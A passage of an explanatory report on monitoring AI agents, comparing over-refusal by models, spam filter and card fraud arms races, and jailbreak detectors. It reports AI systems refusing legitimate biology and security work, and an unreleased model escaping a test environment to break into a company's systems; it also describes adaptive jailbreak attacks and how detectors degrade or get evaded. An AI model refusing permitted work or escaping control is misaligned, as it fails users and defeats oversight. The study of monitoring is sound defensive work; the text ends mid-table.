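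A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence of safety. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of 52 models, also supports this conclusion, since models could refuse dangerous biology questions more often without refusing harmless ones more often.

Newer models still draw complaints. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a question about using saponin, a plant compound, to break open cells in patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, while the earlier Opus 5 and four leading models with downloadable weights answered. This is only one question, but it is an ordinary one for a laboratory that studies infections.

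### Refusals in security

Defenders have to discuss attacks to stop them, so their requests often look like an attacker's. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software and 43.8% of requests to harden systems against attack.

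The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised and 11.6% of those in which they didn't. When the researchers removed the mention of authorisation and tried the same tasks again, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such statements with jailbreaks, where false claims of authority are common. That would be a reasonable inference about an adversary, but it leads models to refuse honest users more often when they explain themselves. The models in the study date from 2024, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

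AI developers have since tried to rely on user claims they can check. Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes that give verified security professionals access with fewer automatic refusals. According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), people in the industry complain of inconsistent results even after verification, with the same request answered in full one day and refused the next. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, describes a developer who asked Claude Code to look for simple security holes in the developer's own project. Claude Code found one that took a single line to fix, but the safeguards then stopped the work, although Anthropic's policy allows people to test their own systems. The developer finished the job with another model.

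Delays caused by refusals can be serious during an attack. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, responded in July 2026 after an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into its systems. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so the company switched to a less restricted one, and the switch delayed its response. Bianco argues that attackers avoid this problem because they can choose models that don't refuse. If so, a stricter filter may slow defenders more than attackers.

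When frustrated users move to a model on their own computers, the original provider can no longer monitor them. Their departure may even improve its monitoring statistics. If half the harmless users left and all the harmful ones stayed, the number of false flags, at a rate of 0.38%, would fall from 3,800 to 1,900 a day. The share of correct flags would double to almost 5%, although the monitor would be no better.

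### When reviewers can't tell

Sending flags to human reviewers reduces wrongful refusals only if the reviewers can work out what a user intended. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports that Anthropic identified about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity. Some users had evaded regional restrictions and hidden the purpose of their work. The people in the published case studies were working scientists, and Anthropic couldn't tell for certain whether anyone intended harm or was doing legitimate research.

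Cases like these take far more than five minutes to review, and they may never get a reliable label. If reviewers record the uncertain ones as harmful, the monitor's false positive rate will look lower than it is. If they record them as harmless, the company may loosen the threshold and let through the kind of user it most wanted to stop.

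## What did the spam arms race show?

People can usually recognise spam when they read it, so spam filters get more reliable labels than monitors for dangerous biology. One public archive of spam goes back to 1998, so researchers can check how spam changed as filters improved.

In 2003, Fawcett urged data-mining researchers to study spam as a data stream that changes both with passing fashions and in response to filters. As spammers distorted the old signals, developers would probably have to put more of their effort into finding new ones.

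### Six filters and twelve years of spam

SpamAssassin is a free spam filter whose rules anyone can read. Each rule looks for one sign of spam, such as a deliberate misspelling of "Viagra", and adds to a message's score when it matches. If the total passes a threshold, usually 5, the filter marks the message as spam.

In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six releases of SpamAssassin from 2002 to 2009 on 2,223,353 messages from the archive. The messages had arrived between 1998 and 2010 at spam traps, addresses that exist only to attract spam. The researchers switched off the rules that consult blacklists of known senders because old copies of the blacklists weren't always available.

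The rules introduced in five of the six releases matched less spam in the years after they came out. The exception was the 2009 release, which was probably too new for spammers to have reacted. The researchers also found which release had the most matching rules for each message. It was the January 2007 release for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Guerra and colleagues concluded that spammers start dropping their old tactics as soon as a new release can detect them.

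Many spammers evidently didn't adapt to newer filters. In 2010, the newest filter release worked best on 60% of spam, while releases that were three to eight years old worked better on the other 40% or so. Some senders may have relied on old bulk-mail software, or believed that the old tricks still worked. Almost all of one large group of messages got past the first three releases, but the 2007 and 2009 releases caught at least 99% of them. Messages of this kind still made up almost half of all spam in 2010.

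Old tactics can also return after developers stop looking for them. The 2009 release added 92 rules and removed 253. In 2010, the 2007 release became the best match for a growing share of spam. Guerra and colleagues suggest that spammers may have gone back to a tactic that the newer filter detected poorly. They recommend combining old filters with new ones.

### Tactics that died out and tactics that persisted

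In 2006, Calton Pu and Steve Webb had described two patterns in the same archive. In extinction, spammers abandon a tactic until it almost disappears. In co-existence, they keep using it even though filters can detect it. Guerra and colleagues found many examples of both by comparing how common each tactic was before and after SpamAssassin began to look for it:

| Tactic | Share of spam before the rule's release | Share of spam after |
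|---|---|---|
| Faulty imitation of a Microsoft Outlook message ID | 23% | 1% |
| Invalid date | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |
| Drug name in the sender's name | 1% | 8% |
| Sending computer that identifies itself by a string of numbers | 2% | 9% |

A spammer can easily stop using capital letters, but may find it harder to change how the sending computer identifies itself, especially when sending through thousands of hijacked home computers.

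The timing doesn't always fit the idea that SpamAssassin drove a tactic to extinction. Pu and Webb thought filters had caused the slow decline of tricks that use HTML, the code behind web pages, to disguise words. SpamAssassin introduced rules against these tricks in 2004, which Guerra and colleagues count as support for this explanation. But the decline started at the end of 2003, so something else must have begun it, perhaps another company's filter.

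*Spam Construction Trends* (Irwin and Friedman, 2008) repeated Pu and Webb's study on 169,274 messages received in South Africa between 2003 and 2007. It classed 51% of tactics as extinct and 31% as co-existing, compared with Pu and Webb's 48% and 13%. The rest fluctuated too much to fit either pattern. The similar extinction figures are weak confirmation, because Pu and Webb hadn't published their exact definitions, and Irwin and Friedman's definition of extinction also counts tactics that were consistently absent from their mail. Each study used only one release of SpamAssassin, so neither could show whether a tactic faded before or after the filter began to detect it.

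### Evidence that spam changed slowly

Terry Sullivan, a member of an internet research group on spam, tested the common belief that spam changes quickly, using about 2,500 messages spanning two and a half years. ASRG's *Update from the Analysis & Characterization Group* (2003) reports that spam changed, but "*very* slowly", with long stable periods between bursts of change.

Sullivan ran the messages through SpamAssassin and used principal component analysis, which condenses many measurements into a few that preserve most of the variation. According to Guerra and colleagues, two of these held 86% of the information. One, which held 70%, stayed the same over time, and the other, which held 16%, changed.

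This is good evidence that most spam looked much the same from year to year, but it doesn't mean that filters were safe. A spammer can get a message past a filter by changing only a few words, as Dalvi's simulated spammer did. A fixed set of rules also can't detect a new trick that none of them covers. And the messages came from one person's collection. Thomas Juntunen (2004) had saved all the spam he received since late 2000.

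Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009), in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, measured how much worse a spam filter performs if nobody updates it. They trained a filter on one month of a person's mail and tested it on a later month. They measured error as the chance that the filter would rate a random legitimate message as more spam-like than a random spam message. In one mailbox, this was 0.02% when the training mail was a month old and 0.1% to 0.2% when it was six or seven months old. In another, it rose only from about 0.015% to 0.025% over ten months. The first increase is relatively large, but even the worst of these filters ranked messages correctly more than 99.7% of the time.

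When the researchers combined new spam with old legitimate mail, the filter started rejecting large numbers of legitimate messages because it had learned to recognise new mail instead of spam. To find the clues it was using, they trained it to separate new messages from old ones. The clues included dates, server names, software versions and whether the clocks were on summer time. Once they removed these clues, mixing old and new mail did far less harm. A company that trains its monitor on this month's harmful sessions and last year's harmless ones could make the same mistake.

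The experiment also allows a rough comparison between spammers and people who had no reason to evade a filter. If spammers were adapting quickly, old examples of spam should become outdated faster than old legitimate mail. In the first mailbox, after the clues were removed, old legitimate mail hurt the filter more than old spam did. In the second, the difference was small. Legitimate mail changes too, for example when someone subscribes to several newsletters, as the owner of the second mailbox had done. So for these two people, over less than a year, spam didn't clearly change faster than legitimate mail.

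### Did spammers react, or did spam just drift?

Developers write rules by studying recent spam, so they target tactics that are common at the time. Some of those tactics would become rarer anyway as products, software and fashions changed, so new rules would match less spam over time even if no spammer had heard of SpamAssassin. Drift could also explain why most releases best fitted spam from the year before they came out, because that was the spam their developers had studied.

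The fall from 65% to 30% means only that other releases matched more rules on more messages, not that the 2007 release caught less than half as much spam. One of those other releases was from 2009, and its developers could learn from the spam of 2007 and 2008.

A developer could separate reaction from drift by writing 100 rules from the same month's spam, releasing 50 of them at random, and running the other 50 privately without blocking anything. Suppose that rules in both sets match an average of 10% of spam each at first, and that a year later the released rules average 3% and the private ones 8%. Drift would explain about 2 points of the released rules' 7-point fall, and spammers' reactions to those rules would explain the other 5. The 5 might be an underestimate, because a spammer who replaces a whole program to escape a released rule may escape some private rules too.

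None of the large studies made this comparison. *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam* (Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda, 2018) did test classifiers that no spammer had ever faced, each trained on one year's spam and tested on other years between 2000 and 2016. Those trained on spam from 2005, 2010 and 2015 remained accurate throughout, but one trained on the much smaller collection from 2000 got much worse after 2001. The thesis did not compare these classifiers with a deployed one. All its legitimate mail also came from Enron, an American company that went bankrupt in 2001. The names "dave" and "daren" became strong evidence that a message was legitimate, so a classifier could do well partly by recognising Enron mail.

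Filter developers' own records come closer to the right comparison. jmason.ie's *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005) follows a rule that looked for an unusual format in the line separating the parts of an email. The rule matched 17% of the project's spam and no legitimate mail. It was publicly visible from May 2004 but didn't appear in a release until September. It worked about equally well for those four months, then declined slowly, and still matched a good share of spam the following May. The timing suggests some reaction to the release, but this is only one rule, and the developer picked it to show that rules can last.

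Some reactions were much faster. In Apache SpamAssassin's *Rules Project*, the contributor Loren Wilton reports that a rule usually lost about 80% of its effectiveness within 16 hours of being posted on the users' mailing list. Rules that anyone could download but nobody had posted there didn't fade this way. Ordinary drift should affect both kinds of rule equally and rarely has so large an effect in 16 hours, so some spammers were probably reading the list. However, Wilton gives no data, and says that a few posted rules never faded and others recovered months later.

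Similar evidence comes from Hotmail, Microsoft's email service. *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007) describes filtering techniques that worked well on a broad range of old mail, but spam adapted to them appeared within a week of deployment. In 2003, 5% of spam sent to Hotmail disguised letters as numerical codes. Soon after Hotmail and others began to detect this trick, spammers stopped using it. Another trick, which split words with invisible HTML tags, was harder to detect, and its share of spam rose from 7% to 15% in a year.

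These results are consistent with Sullivan's if spammers react mainly to the filters that matter most to them. A spammer could open Hotmail accounts and send them test messages until one got through. This was worth the effort because the same message could then reach millions of people, but few spammers would do as much to reach one person's mailbox.

In the early 2000s, spammers began adding random text to their messages, which defeats filters that look for many copies of the same email. SpamAssassin's developers assumed that open-source filters had provoked this. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?*, they later learned from a spamming program's documentation that the real reason was AOL's secret filter, which spammers had apparently worked out how to evade by trial and error. AOL was therefore facing an adaptive adversary, while smaller filters that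 had to deal with the same random text were facing drift, since the spammers would have added it even if those filters hadn't existed.

### Why the filters succeeded

By 2007, spam made up as much as 80% of email, but Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman report that only a small fraction of it reached users. In *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto* (2014), Hearn, a former member of Gmail's abuse team, thought it plausible to say that Gmail had won, at least for the time being. Neither result depended on a rule that spammers couldn't evade.

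Email companies learned to change their spam filters quickly. Microsoft trained its first filter on mail from 20 people and then left it alone for many months. Later, Hotmail asked more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message they had received, and could train a new filter in about an hour. Gmail gave each sender a reputation based largely on users' reports. At first the calculation took hours, and spammers tried to send their messages before it finished, so Gmail built a system that updated reputations continuously.

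The companies also relied on signals that cost money to change. Rewording an advertisement is almost free, but a spammer has to pay for new internet addresses, domain names and accounts. Hearn says Gmail's defences against automated sign-ups quadrupled the black-market price of its accounts from about $25 per thousand. Links were an especially useful signal because spammers need customers to reach a shop. When spammers broke up their links to hide them from filters, many customers couldn't put them back together, and profits fell. Gmail also let bad reputations spread, so a known bad link damaged the reputation of any new address that sent it, and a spammer had to change everything at once.

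This pressure pushed some spammers towards more serious crimes. According to Hearn, from about 2010 some of them broke into people's accounts and sent spam to their contacts, which let them use the account owners' good reputations instead of building their own. Gmail spent another two and a half years fighting these break-ins.

Filters could also be useful even if they missed some spam. Gmail had to let messages from unknown senders through at first, because it couldn't learn whether the messages were spam until somebody had received them. Hotmail blocked a message only when it was nearly certain to be spam. Fawcett cites the technology chief of an email-filtering company, who argued that losing even a little legitimate mail defeats the purpose of a filter, since users then have to search their spam folders.

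The company with AI agents could copy the fast updates and the use of signals that are hard to fake, but it would struggle to collect enough labeled examples of harm. If 80% of mail is spam, 100,000 randomly chosen messages include about 80,000 examples of it, whereas at the company's base rate of 0.01%, 100,000 randomly chosen sessions would include about ten harmful ones. Copying the practice of letting unknown senders through at first would also be much riskier, because an agent's first action could delete a database.

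### Machine-written spam

Language models have made it easy to write a different version of an email for every recipient. *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes how the security company Barracuda and researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago studied malicious and unwanted emails from February 2022 to April 2025. They trained detectors to recognise machine-written text, treating emails from before ChatGPT's release as human-written. They estimated that by April 2025 language models were generating at least 51% of spam, compared with only 14% of business email compromise, in which a criminal typically poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment.

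Columbia Engineering's *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails* (2025) reports that attackers mainly used AI to correct errors and improve their writing, and didn't change their strategies much. They also produced several versions of the same message, which could help them evade filters that look for copies. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports that attackers were also running A/B tests to see which versions worked best. Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia researchers, told Shein that machine-written spam wasn't a worry as long as it remained text.

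The 51% figure doesn't show that spammers were reacting to filters or that more spam was getting through. Better writing also persuades readers, so spammers would probably have started using chatbots even if nobody had filtered their mail.

Personalised messages may be a bigger problem. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with 7,700 participants. The researchers searched the web for each person's email address and had a language model write a phishing message based on what they found. These messages got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones, at very little cost. Generic messages written by a model did no better than those written by a person, so the advantage came from the personal details.

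A message written for one person has no copies for a filter to match, and only one recipient can report it. But it still needs a sender and usually a link. If attackers reuse these across thousands of personalised messages, a reputation system like Gmail's can connect the messages.

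## What has payment fraud shown?

Many phishing messages are attempts to steal card details, and the banks that issue the cards run monitors to catch the payments that follow. These monitors are more like the AI company's than spam filters are, because fraud is rare, a small team reviews the flags, and a fraudulent payment can look just like an honest one. Central banks and payment bodies also publish fraud figures, which show what happened across whole countries after banks made one kind of fraud harder.

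### From payment to investigator

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical system, based on the one the researchers' industrial partner uses. When someone tries to pay, the terminal checks the PIN, the balance and whether the bank has blocked the card. Simple rules then refuse payments that are almost certainly fraudulent. The bank authorises the rest but keeps examining them. It compares each payment with the cardholder's habits and uses hand-written rules and a statistical model to score its risk. A payment made on a different continent less than an hour after the previous one might score 0.95 out of 1. Investigators phone the holders of the riskiest cards and block any card that a thief has used.

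The model's training labels come from two sources. Investigators label payments quickly, but only for the cards they check. For all other payments, the bank has to wait for cardholders to notice and dispute fraud. If nobody disputes a payment within, say, a month, the bank treats it as genuine, so missed fraud enters the training data labeled as genuine.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues measured how much these delays matter. They used 54.8 million online payments by European cardholders, made over about ten months in 2014 and 2015, of which 0.24% were fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that full labels arrived 15 days late. The table gives the average number of those 100 cards that thieves had really used:

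| What the model learned from | Cards with real fraud, per 100 checked |
|---|---|
| One early period, with no retraining | 23 |
| All payments from 15 to 30 days ago | 24 |
| All payments from the last 15 days, with correct labels (impossible in practice) | 31 |
| Only investigators' verdicts from the last 30 days | 36 |
| Verdicts and older payments, in two separate models whose scores are averaged | 38 |

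Having labels two weeks sooner would have raised the number from 24 to 31. But with late labels, retraining every day was barely better than never retraining, possibly because fraud comes in short bursts that are often over by the time the labels arrive. The data don't show why a burst ends. The fraudsters might notice that the bank is blocking their cards, or run out of stolen card numbers.

The investigators' verdicts were so useful because they covered recent, suspicious payments, which are the hardest to classify. These payments are also a biased sample. But in a similar test with a shorter delay, a standard correction for the bias reduced the number of real frauds found per 100 cards from 32 to 26. This happened because the correction gave the least weight to the riskiest payments, which were the most informative.

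Dal Pozzolo and colleagues don't expect investigators to check ordinary-looking payments as well, because each check would leave a riskier card unchecked. A bank can manage without these random audits because cardholders report many of the frauds it misses. The AI company can't rely on its customers to do the same, since they may never find out that an agent copied their data.

### Habits and tactics

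Card payments change partly because customers spend more and buy different things during holidays. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) found that shifts in card payments were strongly periodic, as one would expect if people's habits follow the calendar. A bank can prepare for this kind of change by looking at last December's payments before this December.

Fraudsters also change their tactics, so last year's data may be little help in predicting what they will do next. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues count both kinds of change as drift. To simulate a sudden change, they joined payments from two non-consecutive months. Precision fell by 12.5% from the first month to the second for a model that used only late labels, and by 7.7% for the combined model. Fresh verdicts help whatever the cause of the change, so we can't tell from this result how much of the change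 came from fraudsters reacting to the bank. Chip cards provide better evidence, because banks and shops introduced them at known times to stop a particular kind of fraud.

### The switch to chip cards

The magnetic stripe on a card holds the same data for every payment, so a thief who copies it can make a working counterfeit. A chip generates a new code each time, which makes copying the chip's data almost useless. But a chip protects only payments made in person, so a thief can still type a stolen card number into a website.

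American card networks encouraged the switch by changing who pays for fraud. From October 2015, a shop without a chip terminal generally had to bear the loss if someone used a counterfeit of a chip card there. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, and King (2019), in *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment*, report what happened next, using Federal Reserve data:

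| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of in-person card spending that used a chip | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| In-person fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| In-person fraud per $10,000 spent | $12.17 | $9.34 |
| Remote fraud, mostly online | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| Remote fraud per $10,000 spent | $15.50 | $18.71 |

Counterfeit fraud fell from $3 billion to $2.6 billion, according to the Federal Reserve (2018). Total card fraud still rose slightly because remote fraud grew by more than in-person fraud fell.

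### Displacement or more online shopping?

Remote fraud would have grown even if no fraudster had changed tactics, because people were spending more online. The figures in the table imply that remote spending rose by about 11%, from $2.19 trillion to $2.44 trillion. At the 2015 fraud rate, that growth would have raised remote fraud to about $3.79 billion. Growth in spending accounts for about $0.39 billion, or a third, of the $1.17 billion increase, and the higher fraud rate accounts for the other $0.78 billion.

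That $0.78 billion nearly matches the fall in in-person fraud, but this doesn't prove that the same criminals moved online. Gerdes and colleagues report that the overall rate of card fraud, including cash withdrawals, had already risen by about a third between 2012 and 2015, when chip payments were still rare. Some of the increase in 2016 may have continued that trend.

Analysts disagreed at the time about the usual explanation, that chip cards push fraud online. Before the United States switched to chip cards, two analysts at the research firm Javelin told Digital Transactions that this explanation overlooked the explosive growth of online shopping. But Julie Conroy of the research firm Aite said in American Banker's *Can we blame EMV for rising online fraud?* that remote fraud was growing faster than online shopping in several countries.

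King's figures suggest that the answer varies by country. In Britain, which had finished most of its switch by 2010, card fraud rose by 55% between 2010 and 2017. Card spending rose faster, so the fraud rate fell from £7.40 to £7.00 per £10,000. In Australia, where the rules on who pays for fraud changed in 2013 and 2014, the fraud rate nearly doubled over the same period, which spending growth can't explain.

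The location of the fraud is stronger evidence of displacement than its growth. Australian cash machines didn't have to accept chips until the end of 2016, two or three years after the change in shops. Counterfeit fraud rose in the meantime, as criminals kept using copied cards at cash machines, then fell in 2017 to its lowest level since the switch began. Online shopping can't explain this pattern. Most of the remaining counterfeit fraud on British cards took place abroad, and it fell sharply in 2016 and 2017. King thinks this was probably due to the spread of chips in other countries, particularly the United States.

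The American improvement didn't last for every kind of card. Hayashi (2025), in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration*, calculated counterfeit fraud rates for debit payments made through networks such as Visa and Mastercard. The rate fell from $9.00 per $10,000 in 2015 to $6.60 in 2017, but rose to $9.10 by 2021, although most in-person payments used a chip by then. In Australia and France, the rate was about $0.10.

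A trick that Hayashi describes may be part of the explanation. Criminals copy the stripe of a real card onto a counterfeit with a deliberately damaged chip. When the terminal can't read the chip, it may fall back on the stripe. This fallback was there for honest customers with faulty cards, but it also gave criminals a way around the chip. The AI company would have the same problem if its agents could still use an older, unmonitored connection whenever the monitored one failed.

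### Treating the fraudster as a player

Researchers have studied payment fraud as a game similar to Dalvi's between a filter and a spammer. In a 2017 study, Zeager, Sridhar and Fogal worked out which strategy would get the most fraudulent payments past a simple classifier, assumed that fraudsters would adopt it, and retrained the classifier in advance. *Detecting Fraud in Adversarial Environments* (Mead, Lewris and colleagues, 2018) reports that classifiers retrained in this way did better than ones that never changed.

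Mead and colleagues extended the work with a simulated fraudster who learns by trial and error. They built a classifier using samples from a financial institution's records of nearly 86 million card payments. The fraudster pays $50 for each stolen card and then chooses between small payments worth $5 and large ones worth $50. Each card stops working when the classifier declines a payment or after five payments.

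A fraudster using 200 stolen cards against a fixed threshold soon found the best strategy and stuck to it. When Mead and colleagues changed the threshold at random every 64 cards, the fraudster captured a smaller share of the available money, and the share fell further with changes every 32 or 16 cards. Changing the threshold more often than every 16 cards made little further difference. These results begin to answer Lowd and Meek's open question of how well an attacker would do against a filter that changes often. But the classifier was weak, with only a 64% chance of rating a randomly chosen fraudulent payment as riskier than a randomly chosen honest one. They also measured only the fraudster's takings, so their results don't show how many honest customers the changing thresholds would have turned away.

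In *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a game model on real fraudsters' payments through a large online payment company. In January 2023, fraudsters discovered flaws in the company's detector and falsified their transactions to exploit them, which doubled its loss rate that month.

The researchers' model treats each feature of a payment, such as the age of the account, as a separate game. Suppose that faking a feature costs the fraudster C and brings an extra profit of ΔU if the detector relies on that feature. The detector should then use the feature with probability

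p = min(1, C/ΔU).

At that probability, the fraudster's expected gain from faking the feature, pΔU, is no greater than the cost of faking it. As with random inspection, the fraudster can know the probability without knowing what the detector will do next. The detector uses features more often if they are expensive to fake. For example, an account about six months old costs a fraudster around $42, compared with $21 for a new one. Using security experts' estimates of such costs, Tan and colleagues set the probabilities at 90% for the most expensive features and 65% for the cheapest. They combined this model with an ordinary one that always uses every feature, and relied on the ordinary one unless the two gave unusually different scores.

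They trained the system on payments from October and November 2022 and tested it on the next two months, which included the attack. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of frauds caught. In a day-by-day comparison, the combined system's F1 score was 67.5% higher on average than the ordinary model's. In another comparison using the company's payments, the gain was smaller, from 0.534 to 0.666, or about 25%. Either would be a useful improvement, but the larger figure probably depends on how the researchers averaged good and bad days.

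Robustness reduced performance only slightly. On a public dataset with no attack, the combined system's F1 score was 3.45% below the ordinary model's, while four standard forms of adversarial training reduced the score by 27% to 37%. Adversarial training can reduce performance much less when researchers adapt it to payments. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that lost less than 7% without an attack and prevented performance drops of about 30% on real card data.

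These later studies support Zeager's approach, though most of the attacks in them were simulated. The most realistic test is the deployment that Tan and colleagues describe, in which fraudsters' estimated costs rose by about 20% and daily attack attempts fell by 10% to 20%. Regulatory data also showed attackers moving to other payment platforms, so some of the fraud the payment company avoided probably fell on other companies' customers.

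### Refusing honest customers

A false alarm can do more harm before a payment is authorised than after. If the bank wrongly declines a payment, the customer may leave without buying anything, whereas a false alarm after authorisation only leads to an unnecessary phone call by an investigator. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore recommend that the rules for blocking payments be very precise. The later stages can tolerate more false alarms.

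Suppose a shop makes $10 of profit on a $100 sale and loses the full $100 if the payment is fraudulent. Refusing the payment makes sense if the probability of fraud is above 10/(10 + 100), or 9.1%. At that threshold, the shop would turn away ten honest customers for every fraudster. If one in five of those honest customers never came back, and each would have brought in another $100 of profit, a wrongful refusal would cost $30 on average, and the threshold should rise to about 23%.

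The official fraud figures show how quickly these refusals could add up. According to Gerdes and colleagues, American card fraud in 2016 came to $13.46 per $10,000 spent. If banks wrongly declined 1% of honest spending, shops would lose about $100 of sales per $10,000. At a profit margin of 10%, that would be $10 of lost profit, nearly as much as the fraud itself, even if every customer came back. (The loss would be smaller if some customers paid another way.)

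### Fraud that the customer authorises

Payment fraud in the European Economic Area rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, according to the European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025). Fraud stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all payments. European rules now require strong customer authentication for many payments, which usually means a second confirmation, such as with a phone. The Authority found that this authentication still works against the kinds of fraud it was designed to stop.

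Most of the recent growth in payment fraud has been in credit transfers. A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report* puts fraudulent card payments at €1.3 billion in 2024, up 4%, and fraudulent credit transfers at €2.5 billion, up 24%. Transfer fraud therefore grew by nearly €500 million, about ten times as much as card fraud, so a bank that measured only card fraud would have missed most of the increase.

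The European Banking Authority warns in particular about criminals who manipulate people into making payments themselves. King reports that Britain began collecting figures on this fraud in 2017, when it accounted for £236 million, or nearly a quarter of the country's payment fraud. Stronger authentication does little to prevent it, because the person confirming the payment is the account holder. The AI company would have the same problem if a criminal persuaded an honest customer to have an agent send a database to the wrong address. The customer's identity and past behaviour would not look suspicious, so the monitor would have to examine where the data were going.

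## What have jailbreak arms races shown?

Someone who finds a jailbreak can share it with many others. In 2023, visitors to the website JailbreakChat posted jailbreaks and voted on which ones worked. Archived copies of the site show when each jailbreak became popular, so researchers can use them to measure how quickly a detector goes out of date.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, compiled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. The harmless queries came from real conversations with a chatbot. The researchers collected about 900 of the jailbreaks from forums and similar sites and checked them by hand. They simulated the other 3,000 by randomly drawing ten for each day from 76 jailbreaks on JailbreakChat. The draws favoured either the jailbreaks with the most votes, which a novice would probably find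 first, or those gaining votes fastest, which an experienced user might prefer.

One detector was trained on the first month of data and not updated afterward. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. If all of the company's 100 harmful sessions a day were jailbreaks, this detector would go from missing one every five days to missing five or six a day.

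The researchers retrained another detector every week, using its own verdicts on that week's queries as labels. Over the whole period it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with about 4% for the fixed detector at the same false positive rate. Retraining with correct human labels for every query worked no better.

These results don't show how well either detector would work against people trying to evade it. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. This must be true of the 2023 data, because the detector didn't exist when people wrote those jailbreaks. The jailbreaks did change partly because AI companies were training their models to resist known ones, but the detector faced only drift, since attackers weren't reacting to it. Small spam filters were in the same position when spammers added random text to get past AOL.

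### Learning from its own verdicts

A detector can learn from its own verdicts if jailbreaks change gradually. Suppose it recognises any jailbreak within 1 unit of one it has already learned, and popular jailbreaks move 0.2 units a week. Each week's jailbreaks are close enough for the detector to label correctly, and training on them extends its reach by 0.2 units. Without retraining, it would start to miss them in the sixth week.

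If somebody invents a jailbreak 3 units away, the detector labels it harmless, and the next round of training reinforces that label for similar prompts. Unlike missed card fraud, a successful jailbreak has no victim who will notice and report it, so the mistake is likely to stay in the training data.

Self-labelling also needs a first detector trained on enough data. When the researchers trained the first detector on one week of data instead of a month, the self-labelling version missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, while a detector that never retrained missed 2.0%. Retraining only on the half of the data that the detector was least sure about, to save computing time, raised the miss rate from 0.2% to 2.2%, which was again no better than not retraining.

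The company's low base rate would create a further problem. In Piet and colleagues' data, about one query in six is a jailbreak. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector would wrongly label about 20 harmless queries as jailbreaks, alongside nearly 3,900 correct labels. On the company's traffic, it would label about 1,000 harmless sessions and 100 harmful ones as harmful every day, so ten out of eleven of its examples of harm would be wrong. Reviewers would have to check the flags before each retraining. The company's team could almost manage about 1,100 flags a day, but labelling would no longer be automatic.

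### Recognising a jailbreak by its effects

Piet and colleagues built another monitor, which ignores the wording, to catch jailbreaks that look like nothing in the training data. It starts with conversations in which the model gave a harmful answer. A language model separates the harmful request from the rest of the prompt, and the monitor then combines the rest with ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm. If at least five kinds of harm appear in the answers, the monitor flags the prompt as containing a jailbreak that works in general.

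The behaviour-based monitor needs no training, and its accuracy stayed constant over the ten months. At a false positive rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer, while the self-labelling detector missed 0.2% of all jailbreaks. But the behaviour-based monitor did better on two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak that weren't in the data. It detected 51% of the successful attacks of one kind and 79% of the other, compared with 10% and 14% for the self-labelling detector.

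An attacker can easily change a jailbreak's wording, but a jailbreak that stops producing harmful answers is useless. The monitor therefore relies on something hard to fake, as Gmail did when it tracked spammers' links. It still missed some jailbreaks that were weak or worked for only one request. It also acts after the model has answered, and a false positive rate of 1% would give the company 10,000 false flags a day. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to flag possible new jailbreaks for analysts, who could then add confirmed examples to the other detector's training data.

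### Attackers who try again

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) builds on research from October 2025 in which defences that had looked strong on fixed tests mostly failed against attackers who adapted. It compares fixed and adaptive attacks on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 300 harmful requests. In the fixed test, each model faced one ready-made prompt per request. In the adaptive test, another language model wrote the prompts, read the replies and had up to ten attempts at each request.

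The researchers compared several defences that don't require retraining the model. One adds a reminder of the model's safety obligations after the user's message. Another puts markers around the message and tells the model to treat everything inside as data. A layered defence does both, and also has the model check its own answer before releasing it. The table gives the share of requests for which the attacker got a harmful answer:

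| Defence | Qwen, fixed test | Qwen, adaptive test | Llama, fixed test | Llama, adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
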